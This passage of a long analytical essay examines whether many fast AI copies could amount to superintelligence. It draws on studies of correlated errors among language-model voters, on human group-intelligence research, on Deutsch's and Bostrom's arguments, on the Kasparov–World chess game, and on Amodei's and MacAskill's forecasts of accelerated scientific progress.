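Shared errors also limit how accurate a majority can become. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models voters whose hidden scores on each question have a correlation of r. If each voter is right with probability a, even an unlimited group errs with probability

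Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 0.7 and r = 0.2, the group is wrong 12% of the time. With r = 0.5, it is wrong 23% of the time.

The same limits apply to one fast copy that tries a problem a thousand times, because all its attempts come from the same model. Grace suggests that one fast system could replace a varied group by trying different approaches. This would therefore work only if the approaches really differ.

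### Measured errors in language models

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They measured each team's effective number of different answers, which is 4 for a team split evenly between four answers. On difficult multiple-choice questions, when the copies debated, this number levelled off at about 1.2 as the teams grew. Some of this agreement is harmless, since copies that all answer correctly also agree. But the copies tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which limited the value of adding more of them.

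Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. People might also exceed the random rate, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

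*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

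On this and two similar datasets, nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 voters, while Kohli estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison may be unfair to the models because people also supplied the answer key, so some of the models' shared errors could be cases where most people were wrong. Newer models have since replaced some of those on the panel, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

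Other tasks give similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable checker could have found correct answers that the vote missed.

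For open-ended questions, the evidence is less clear. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When the same model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

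*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity remained, but neither team had a comparable set of human answers. In the paper's own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time involved a river, a comparison that people have also long favoured.

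### Can different prompts or models restore variety?

Changing the instructions has had mixed results. Kohli found that rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or making the models' output more random hardly changed the effective number of voters. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. Their strongest prompts reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

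In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested roles and models separately. They used three small models on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, with teams of 2 to 16 agents. In some teams, each agent received a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows the results when agents voted.

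| How the agents differed | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16 | 65.5% |
| Personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Personas and models | 2 | 76.9% |

Personas alone added only half a point to the best score. Part of the gain from mixing models may come from including a stronger model, since the scores for identical agents are averages over all three models. Mixing models from different companies also doesn't always help. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of voters fell to 1.93.

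A mixed group can still be useful for choosing among answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each question. On all seven tests, choosing by agreement across different models scored between half a point and 20 points higher than choosing the answer the first model gave most often.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving copies different tools. Tools should help most when they give the copies different information. For example, ten copies that each examine a different laboratory's data have ten sets of observations, even if they interpret them the same way. Training copies on different specialities might also make their errors less similar, but Kohli describes the effect of such training on panels as an open question.

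### What experiments on human groups show

Variety alone doesn't make a group good. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained over 40% of the differences in performance. This factor was only weakly linked to the members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members read other people's emotions well and took more equal turns in conversation.

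Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and argued that it did not support a single general factor. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported experiments in which individual IQ explained most of the differences between groups. A 2021 analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others again found a general factor, and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. None of this work shows that variety itself makes groups better. Copies that cooperate well could make an excellent group if cooperation matters most, and the best group might even be copies of the most able person if individual ability matters most.

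In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page argued for variety using simulations in which problem solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each solver checked the values at a few fixed distances ahead and moved whenever it found a higher one. A team of ten randomly chosen solvers ended about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than a team of the ten best. The best solvers had similar methods, so they got stuck in the same places.

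Hong and Page also proved a theorem that supports the same conclusion, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost directly from the theorem's assumptions. They guarantee that wherever the search gets stuck, some type of solver can improve on the result, so a random group large enough to contain every type must find the best solution. The "best" group in the proof consists of copies of a single solver that sometimes gets stuck. The theorem shows how copies can fail, but it doesn't show that a real group of different people will always include someone who can improve on the result. Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that groups of the best solvers could win when the values varied more smoothly, so that skill on one problem carried over to others.

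### What copies do better

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power. Faster input and output, faster thinking, larger memory and the ability to move between computers would help even a single system. The other two, exact copying and high-bandwidth sharing of experience, matter most for groups. If a skill takes a month to learn, a thousand people need a thousand months of training in total, but a thousand copies need only one month if one copy can learn the skill and share it with the rest.

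In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that uses these advantages. The company copies its best engineers and even whole teams that have worked well together. Copies of the chief executive replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. These copies share the same goals and judgement, so the company needs less supervision. A central mind sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they learned. Patel is describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only "25% sure" that the picture is roughly right.

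Some of these abilities already exist.

| Ability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying a model together with its notes and the text it has read | In use |
| Sharing text, code and files between agents | In use |
| Combining what many copies learn into one set of weights | Routine in training, but working agents usually keep fixed weights |
| Exchanging internal states instead of words, with almost no misunderstanding | A forecast for working organisations |
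| A central mind that absorbs everything its copies learn | A forecast |
| Copying an entire successful company | A forecast |

Claims about how well copies coordinate are also partly forecasts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes a research product in which Anthropic wrote the agents' roles into the instructions by hand. It predicted that developers would train models to divide work and resolve conflicts on their own. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run already organised some of their own cooperation, but agents running the same model can still undo one another's work, as happened in Cursor's first swarm.

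Sharing answers can also reduce variety. On open-ended mathematics problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna's 30 copies had about six effective answers when they revised their work alone, but only 1.8 when they saw one another's answers. Debate did not make the teams significantly more accurate than working alone did. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims. Copies that need independent opinions should therefore write down their answers before comparing them.

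Patel's 30,000 identical managers would share blind spots. Patel expects profits and losses to correct a company whose internal plans drift from reality, but this correction is slow, and the company might repeat a mistake in every department before the losses appear.

### When to choose copies or different people

Copies are better when tests catch most errors, when the work divides into separate pieces, or when everyone must follow the same method. They can also make better judgements than a group of different people if each copy is much better than the people available. Different people, or models with different errors, are more useful for forecasting, choosing research directions and reviewing the copies' work.

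Suppose that a model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and all its copies make the same mistakes. A majority vote of nine people who are each right 65% of the time would score about 83% if their errors were independent. If the nine shared enough errors to be only as accurate as five independent people, they would score about 76%, and one copy of the model would be the better choice.

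## Can speed or numbers make up for weaker thinking?

Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at very high speed, would produce any human insight. He plainly expected that it wouldn't, and few people would disagree. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a mind already at human level. Speed and numbers can make up for weaker thinking when each attempt has some chance of success, although the number of attempts needed may be far too large to be practical. They can't supply an ability that is missing altogether, and nobody knows whether people are missing any important ones.

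### The fast dog

A mind that needs t years to solve a problem would need t/k years if it ran k times as fast. A thousandfold speedup would therefore reduce a thousand years of work to one. But if the mind would never solve the problem, t is infinite and no speedup helps. A dog, for example, seems unable to prove a theorem however fast it thinks.

Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. He also attributed part of our advantage over animals to speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. The two remarks are compatible, because imagining what would happen saves a lot of time, but speeding up an animal that lacks this ability would not create it.

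Hutter likewise wrote that humans are more intelligent than dogs rather than faster, even if we can't say exactly why. A dog watching people in slow motion would understand them no better. He saw no good argument that people are near the top of the scale of possible intelligence, though he could not rule it out. If people were near the top, he reasoned, we could record a society of fast minds, play the recording in slow motion and understand it.

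We can't settle whether speed or numbers make up for weaker thinking by listing problems that people could never solve. If we can state a problem clearly, we already understand part of it. There may be other problems that we can't even state, just as a dog can't state a theorem.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind stands to us as we stand to dogs. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Together with what Deutsch said in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, the argument runs as follows:

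1. If another mind only has more speed or memory, we can add both with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper.
2. If it has special hardware, such as a brain region for mathematical insight, that region still works by receiving and sending signals. A device that computes the same signals would do the same job, and we could connect one to our own brains.
3. If neither addition would help, part of the world must be inexplicable. Deutsch regards this as an appeal to the supernatural.

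He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. If so, other minds can differ from ours in speed, memory and knowledge, but not in what they could come to understand.

Deutsch can accept Vinge's view that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight. He told Patel that an ape could in principle have a fully human intellect, but only after intricate changes to its neurons, because it lacks the right program. He believes our ancestors acquired that program in a single jump, and that there are no levels above it.

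The third step is the weakest. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees even though it isn't supernatural, so a theory could be beyond us and still make sense to some other mind. To rule this out, Deutsch has to assume that human understanding is already universal, which is what he set out to prove. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that people couldn't think of an idea that was beyond them, so we can't easily check whether such ideas exist.

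### In principle and in practice

The computational part of the argument is much stronger. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and storage. A person with enough paper can follow the same instructions by hand, but this proves only that they would finish eventually.

DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about 98 billion operations to produce one token. A person who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about 3,100 years per token. At a million times human speed, that person would need 27 hours per token and about three years for an answer of 1,000 tokens, which the model writes in 13 seconds.

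Deutsch accepts limits of this sort. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. He says some versions would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. For 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Someone who could barely check them all could check every route for 24 cities after a millionfold speedup. Yet mathematicians with better methods have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities.

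Deutsch could reply that a sped-up person wouldn't check every route either, because they would look for a better method. That is plausible, but we can't infer from universality how long finding one would take. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of n bits, so someone who tries programs blindly needs twice as long for each extra bit. A million copies running at a million times human speed could try 10¹² times as many programs as one person in the same time, which would let them search programs about 40 bits, or five characters of text, longer.

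People have good hunches about where to look, so they don't search blindly. The quality of those hunches is a large part of what we mean by better thinking. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI, writing that brute-force search fails in practically every field beyond toy problems and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

A person can also follow a program without understanding it. A participant in the online discussion wrote that a kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, without knowing what they were for. A person who carried out a superintelligent program by hand might be in the same position. They would have the answer, which may be enough for designing a drug, but they couldn't adapt it to a new case without running the program again.

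Patel raised a more practical objection. He cited a literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of Americans could not do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except in cases of brain damage, if they acquired the necessary culture and wanted to learn. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

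Even if Deutsch is right about what people could learn, his reply shows that this implies little about a particular mind. The friend's brain can learn Mandarin, but speeding it up wouldn't by itself teach him the language. A language model with fixed weights may be even more limited, because it can't retrain itself while it works. Deutsch's argument may not cover such models at all. He guessed that every true AI would be a person and a universal explainer, but he denied that chatbots would become true AIs by getting better at imitating people.

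### Abilities that nobody has

Bostrom's main evidence on the other side comes from abilities that some minds lack. He compared people with other animals, and he also pointed to otherwise normal people who lack one particular ability, such as those with congenital amusia, who can't recognise or hum simple tunes. Their brains have plenty of general processing power, so the ability must depend on specialised circuits. Bostrom inferred that there may be other useful talents no human has, because evolution never produced the circuits for them.

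Suppose a thousand people with amusia have to decide whether two recordings contain the same tune. If none of them can hear the answer, they gain nothing by voting or by listening for a thousand years. But they could measure the frequencies of the notes and write a program to compare them. They could do this because other people have already worked out what a tune is. For a talent that nobody has, there would be no such description to start from.

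Bostrom and Deutsch are partly answering different questions. Bostrom's claim about missing talents concerns direct reach, meaning what a mind can do with the abilities it has now. Deutsch allows a mind to build whatever it lacks and connect it to itself, which Bostrom would count as indirect reach. So both could agree that a fast human might one day acquire a new talent, and that speed would not make up for lacking it until then.

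In practice, we can't tell whether the copies lack an ability or are just very unlikely to succeed. No number of copies helps if each attempt has zero chance of working, but failures never prove that the chance is zero. If a million independent attempts fail, we can be 95% confident only that the chance per attempt is below about three in a million. A billion attempts might still succeed many times. If the chance is 10⁻³⁰, though, a billion attempts would almost certainly all fail.

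### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game on the internet against a team that anyone could join. The team voted on its moves, and more than 50,000 people took part, according to Microsoft, which hosted the game. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes how the World team chose its moves against Kasparov. Each side had about a day per move. Four strong players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves, and roughly 5,000 people then voted. Between 90% and 95% of the voters saw only those recommendations. The rest met on a discussion forum, where 10 to 20 regulars did much of the serious analysis. The most influential adviser was Irina Krush, aged 15, who combined the forum's ideas with her own.

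The World's 50,000 players lost to Kasparov, but Nielsen argued in *Kasparov versus the World* that they played better together than any of them could have alone, even though Kasparov could read much of their discussion. Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than any other and often couldn't tell who was winning. Nielsen gave much of the credit to Krush's public record of possible moves and replies, which saved people from repeating one another's analysis. The World followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

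The team lost partly because it failed to use what its members knew. On move 51, the forum's preferred move narrowly lost the vote, and some people claimed to have cheated by voting many times. To prove this was possible, one member later cast, by himself, 5% of the votes on another move. On move 52, Krush's choice lost narrowly to a weaker one. An email delay kept her recommendation for move 58 off the website, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly.

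But by then the position was lost. Analysis after the game suggested that the World could have drawn with a different 54th move, and that the move it chose allowed Kasparov to force checkmate by move 137 at the latest. Weaker players with more time and computer help found this winning route, which Kasparov had missed in his own analysis immediately after the game.

The result alone is weak evidence of whether the crowd helped. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, which gives her an expected score of 9% to 15% in a normal game, so she would probably have lost without the other 50,000 people. The evidence that they helped is the quality of the play, but that may owe more to a few experts than to the crowd. The same commenter thought that three ordinary grandmasters analysing together would have been favourites against Kasparov at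 this pace.

The World has done both better and worse in other games of this kind. Before Kasparov's game, former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat such a team. In 2024, Viswanathan Anand, another former champion, checkmated the World on move 24 (McShane, 2024). But in 2025, a team of about 143,000 held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Carlsen said the World had played "very, very sound chess" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). These four games had different rules and teams, so they can't show how playing strength depends on the number of players.

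None of these games tests the argument about copies or fast minds. The voters were different people, and most chose between experts' suggestions instead of analyzing the positions themselves. Kasparov had as much time as they did, and help from strong players and computers. A better test would match a thousand copies of an average player, with no experts or engines, against a grandmaster.

Even that test would be easier than science, because a chess player always knows which moves are available, while a scientist may have to think of an option nobody has listed. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random move has a one-in-30 chance of being the best. The chance of picking the best move at random 40 times in a row is about one in 10⁵⁹, which is tiny but not zero. The earlier gains in Elo rating per doubling of time suggest that longer thinking steadily improves those odds.

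### Would millions of human-level systems amount to superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to deny that this would be superintelligence, even if no single system were better than human. They think the central question is whether computing power and other resources can keep growing for long enough.

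Part of this conclusion follows from their definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with large groups of experts, regardless of the quality of its individual thoughts. Enough fast, well-coordinated experts would meet that standard almost automatically.

However, the "human-level" system that Genewein and colleagues describe only has to match the median person, and a million people with median ability in physics would not obviously outperform ten thousand physicists. The copies could do as well as the physicists if they can study and become experts, as Deutsch would expect, or if they are experts already. Genewein and colleagues expect the first such systems to be superhuman at many tasks, but the argument still depends on what the copies know and can learn as well as on how many there are.

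Genewein and colleagues also leave open which kinds of work a large group could do. Human groups benefit from doing many things at once and from having members with different specialities. Today's AI groups, they write, often benefit only from doing many things at once. They list as an open research question whether copies of one model can gain much from specialising, for instance by starting with different instructions.

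### Can AI form new concepts?

The same report describes a possible limit on the copies, called the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors, argues that computation alone can't produce fundamentally new concepts, because that takes a being that experiences the physical world and turns that experience into symbols. If he is right, models may combine human ideas faster than any person but never form a concept as new as force or causality once was. The report suggests that a large group might be superintelligent anyway, but all its members would work within the same stock of concepts.

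Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. The earlier experiment, in which a model trained on text from before 1900 mostly failed to reconstruct modern physics, is consistent with their view. But no person made that leap alone either. More than two centuries of observation and mathematics separate Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's, so a fair comparison would give the model centuries of thinking time and the ability to run experiments.

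The AI proofs of 2026 are the best evidence so far of what models can do with human concepts. AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whatever the barrier is, it doesn't stop models from reaching results that people haven't already reached.

Genewein and colleagues don't think such results disprove the barrier. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing framework, and creating a new framework. They place most of AI's theorem proving so far in the first two kinds, because people supplied the framework. Quantum theory and Cubism are among their examples of the third.

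The fact that people posed the problems isn't enough to justify this classification. In the early nineteenth century, Évariste Galois took up an old question about which equations can be solved with a formula. His answer introduced the mathematical idea of a group, which is now used far beyond equations. A proof of an old conjecture could also introduce a new concept.

We also can't tell whether a proof's ideas are new by checking whether it is built from known parts. In a formal language such as Lean, every new definition is made from earlier ones, and that would be true of Galois's groups as well. The computer check establishes only that a proof is correct. A better sign of new ideas would be that mathematicians use a definition from an AI proof to solve unrelated problems, which may take years to become clear.

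Deutsch sets a different standard. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as mainly choosing motivations, and science as seeing a problem and then guessing at explanations. By that standard, solving famous problems is weak evidence of general intelligence, because people had already identified them as worth solving. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not choose the Navier–Stokes problem themselves.

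The proofs also don't address the part of the worry about the physical world. A mathematician can test a new idea by reasoning, while a physicist has to find concepts that fit existing measurements and then check them against new measurements. An AI system could pass a fairer version of the test by finding a useful physical concept in raw data and predicting something nobody had yet measured.

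## What does the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" assume?

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would consist of millions of AI copies, each faster than a person and more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. Dario Amodei, who coined the phrase, expects such AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. His forecast depends on the speed and number of the copies, but also on his judgement that a shortage of talent is holding back biology's most important discoveries.

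### All three forms at once

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed the properties of what he calls "powerful AI":

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering.
- It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments.
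- It works by itself for hours, days or weeks.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together, perhaps with some groups trained for particular tasks.

This definition combines quality, speed and numbers, but the quality and speed are modest by Bostrom's standards. A mind just above Nobel level is not as far above us as we are above other animals, and he required a speedup of several orders of magnitude. The country qualifies most clearly as a collective superintelligence. Because its members are also cleverer than ordinary people, its success wouldn't show that speed and numbers alone are enough.

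Amodei based his speed range on how quickly AI systems handled text in 2024. They could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, their writing speed was about 1,500 words a minute, or 30 times typing speed. But according to METR, agents finish whole tasks only several times faster than people. The number of copies is easier to defend, since one large data centre could plausibly run about a million copies of a current model. On quality, AI systems have since proved famous open theorems, which was one of his examples, but their results in experimental science were much more uneven in ARIA's tests.

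Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the definition and adds a thought experiment. A country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027, and a national security adviser has to assess the danger. The headline of *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, Fortune's report on the essay (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), presented the 50 million as a prediction for every AI cluster, but Amodei had only asked readers to imagine such a country.

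The scenario's numbers are also imprecise. In the scenario, AI systems run hundreds of times faster than people, but the country takes only ten mental actions for each of ours. Amodei doesn't explain whether 50 million is the number of copies or a measure of their combined work. At ten times human speed, 50 million copies would do as much work as 500 million people, and five million copies would be enough to do the work of 50 million.

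### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return of an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it. If an air force has 100 planes and 80 pilots, another pilot is valuable, but if it has 120 pilots, another adds almost nothing until it buys more planes. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

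He expects five limits to hold superior intelligence back at first, most of which it could gradually loosen. He rejects both the idea that it would solve every problem within days and the idea that social obstacles or a lack of data would make it nearly useless.

| Limit | Example | How intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
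| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | In biology, inventing tools that measure or change one thing at a time |
| Human constraints | Trial regulations, people's habits and the behaviour of governments slow change | Improving the trial system, or making human trials less necessary |
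| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy | None |

The marginal return can be small in chaotic systems. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 10 days, and one a million times more precise extends it by about 20.

This approach is more useful than asking how clever or fast a system is, because it makes us consider what else a task requires. But Amodei gives no measured return for any field, and the return he gives for biology is his own estimate.

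### From one discovery a year to a compressed century

Amodei thinks of AI as a "virtual biologist" who plans and directs research, not just as a tool for analysing data. The table reconstructs his reasoning from that view to his forecast.

| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly everything a biologist does, using robots or human assistants for physical work | The definition of powerful AI | Assumed |
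| About one major discovery a year drives more than half of biology's progress | Examples such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines | Judgement |
| More talent would bring many more of these discoveries | The same few people often make them, many could have come years earlier, and many began as small or neglected projects | Argued |
| Most of them don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once | His experience as a biologist | Judgement |
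| Powerful AI would make them at least ten times as often | The previous two steps | Judgement |
| The rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them | No separate argument | Judgement |
| Clinical trials would not prevent rapid progress | Regulators move faster when a treatment works very well, and approved COVID vaccines in nine months | Argued, mainly from one case |

If all the steps hold, ten years bring about a century of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

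Amodei's evidence about talent is suggestive. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But we can only identify a missed opportunity after someone has taken it, so we don't know how many remain. Amodei also mentions that promising ideas, including mRNA vaccines, were delayed for years because other scientists didn't support them. Those ideas lacked attention or money, which a million more geniuses would also need.

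Making major discoveries ten times as frequent would speed up all of biology tenfold only if the follow-up work sped up just as much. If these discoveries account for half of current progress and everything else continues at its old pace, progress would be only 5.5 times as fast.

Amodei doubts that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both are at least a hundredfold gain, but the second leaves more time for experiments. If a project needs five successive rounds of experiments that take a year each, nobody can finish it in one year. In five years, a large enough country of geniuses could finish thousands of such projects in parallel.

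Some of Amodei's medical predictions go beyond existing trends. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87%, but he thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. He also predicts that human lifespan could double to 150 years, but concedes that we might not know within the decade, because the people who took the treatments would still be alive. Treatments for ageing take longer to test than a COVID vaccine, which shows its effect in months. Amodei hopes for reliable biological signs of ageing that would let researchers test treatments sooner.

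### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure by calculation. Their forecast is for technology as a whole, in a decade that starts soon after AI can do almost all the mental work of human researchers. They use the growth model from the earlier section on groups of people, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4:

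1. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75/2.4 × 4% = 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate.
2. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. New ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly. To keep up, research effort has to grow by 40% a year, which is a factor of 29 over the decade.
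4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a total increase of about 620.

Research effort would more realistically grow steadily than jump at the start. With steady growth, it would have to double every year, making it about 1,000 times as large over a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the same period, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

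The result depends on λ, and many published estimates of λ are much lower than 0.75. If we keep the fivefold yearly growth and adjust β so that the model still fits the past, λ = 0.4 gives about 175 years of progress in the decade, and λ = 0.2, the average in the meta-analysis described earlier, gives about 60.

Research also needs laboratories and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by writing

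research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3,

where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. They take the exponent of 0.7 from labour's share of research spending. If P stays fixed, a century in a decade requires about 9,800 times as much thinking instead of 620. They assume 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

This formula has no ceiling, because enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less generous model in which progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort, because the work that researchers can share runs out first. Ten million times as much effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast. If effort grows steadily, progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade and averages about seven times its original speed over the ten years. The model also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder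 to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is no longer clear under these assumptions.

They give two main answers to the worry that experiments would slow progress. An enormous research workforce could plan each experiment far more carefully, and progress in some fields could make up for delays in others. They expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in drug development. Their century of progress could therefore happen even if Amodei's does not, because his forecast is for a field that depends heavily on slow experiments.

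### Two opposite reasons for a tenfold gain

Liang explains Amodei's estimate with Amdahl's law. If AI makes the routine 90% of scientific work almost instantaneous, the gain is at most tenfold, so a century of progress still takes at least ten years. In Liang's view, the remaining tenth consists of insights that have to come one after another.

Amodei and Liang reach the same number from nearly opposite views of what holds science back, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Amodei expects AI to speed up the rare major discoveries, most of which he considers independent, whereas Liang expects it to speed up everything except the rare insights.

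Liang also gives no measurement to support the 90% figure. If the true share were 80%, the ceiling would be fivefold, and if it were 95%, twentyfold. The ceiling depends on insights coming at human speed. If Amodei's geniuses think ten times as fast and can supply the insights themselves, the remaining tenth shrinks to a hundredth and the ceiling rises to a hundredfold. Waiting for experiments would then be the main limit, as it is in Amodei's account.

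### Obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that the copies would be geniuses in the way that matters. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he predicted that current methods would produce "yes-men on servers". He had been an excellent student who could guess what examiners wanted, but found that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He argued that AI tests reward the same skill, since their questions have known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, contradicted nearly all of his "training data".

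Wolf agrees with Amodei that a few breakthroughs account for most scientific progress, and both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei takes it as evidence that scientists overlook connections within existing knowledge, which a well-read AI should be good at finding. Wolf uses it to show the value of asking whether everyone has misunderstood what something is for.

Wolf also claimed in his essay that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that claim out of date, but they don't refute his main argument. He had predicted that AI would soon find more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians do, and said that this would not be a paradigm shift. In his comparison, a brilliant move in Go is a good answer to a question already defined by the rules, while a breakthrough would be more like inventing Go. He told Fortune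 (2025) that the scientific equivalent of inventing the game is asking truly original questions.

The best reply is that much of Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on asking new questions, since people already want to know how to prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure cancer. But some of the answers may require overturning an accepted theory, and if a model is too deferential to do that, a million copies of it will be too. Wolf's prediction also applied only if developers kept training obedient assistants. They could instead reward models for challenging accepted ideas, although it is hard to tell a good challenge from a bad one before testing it.

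### How much growth comes from research?

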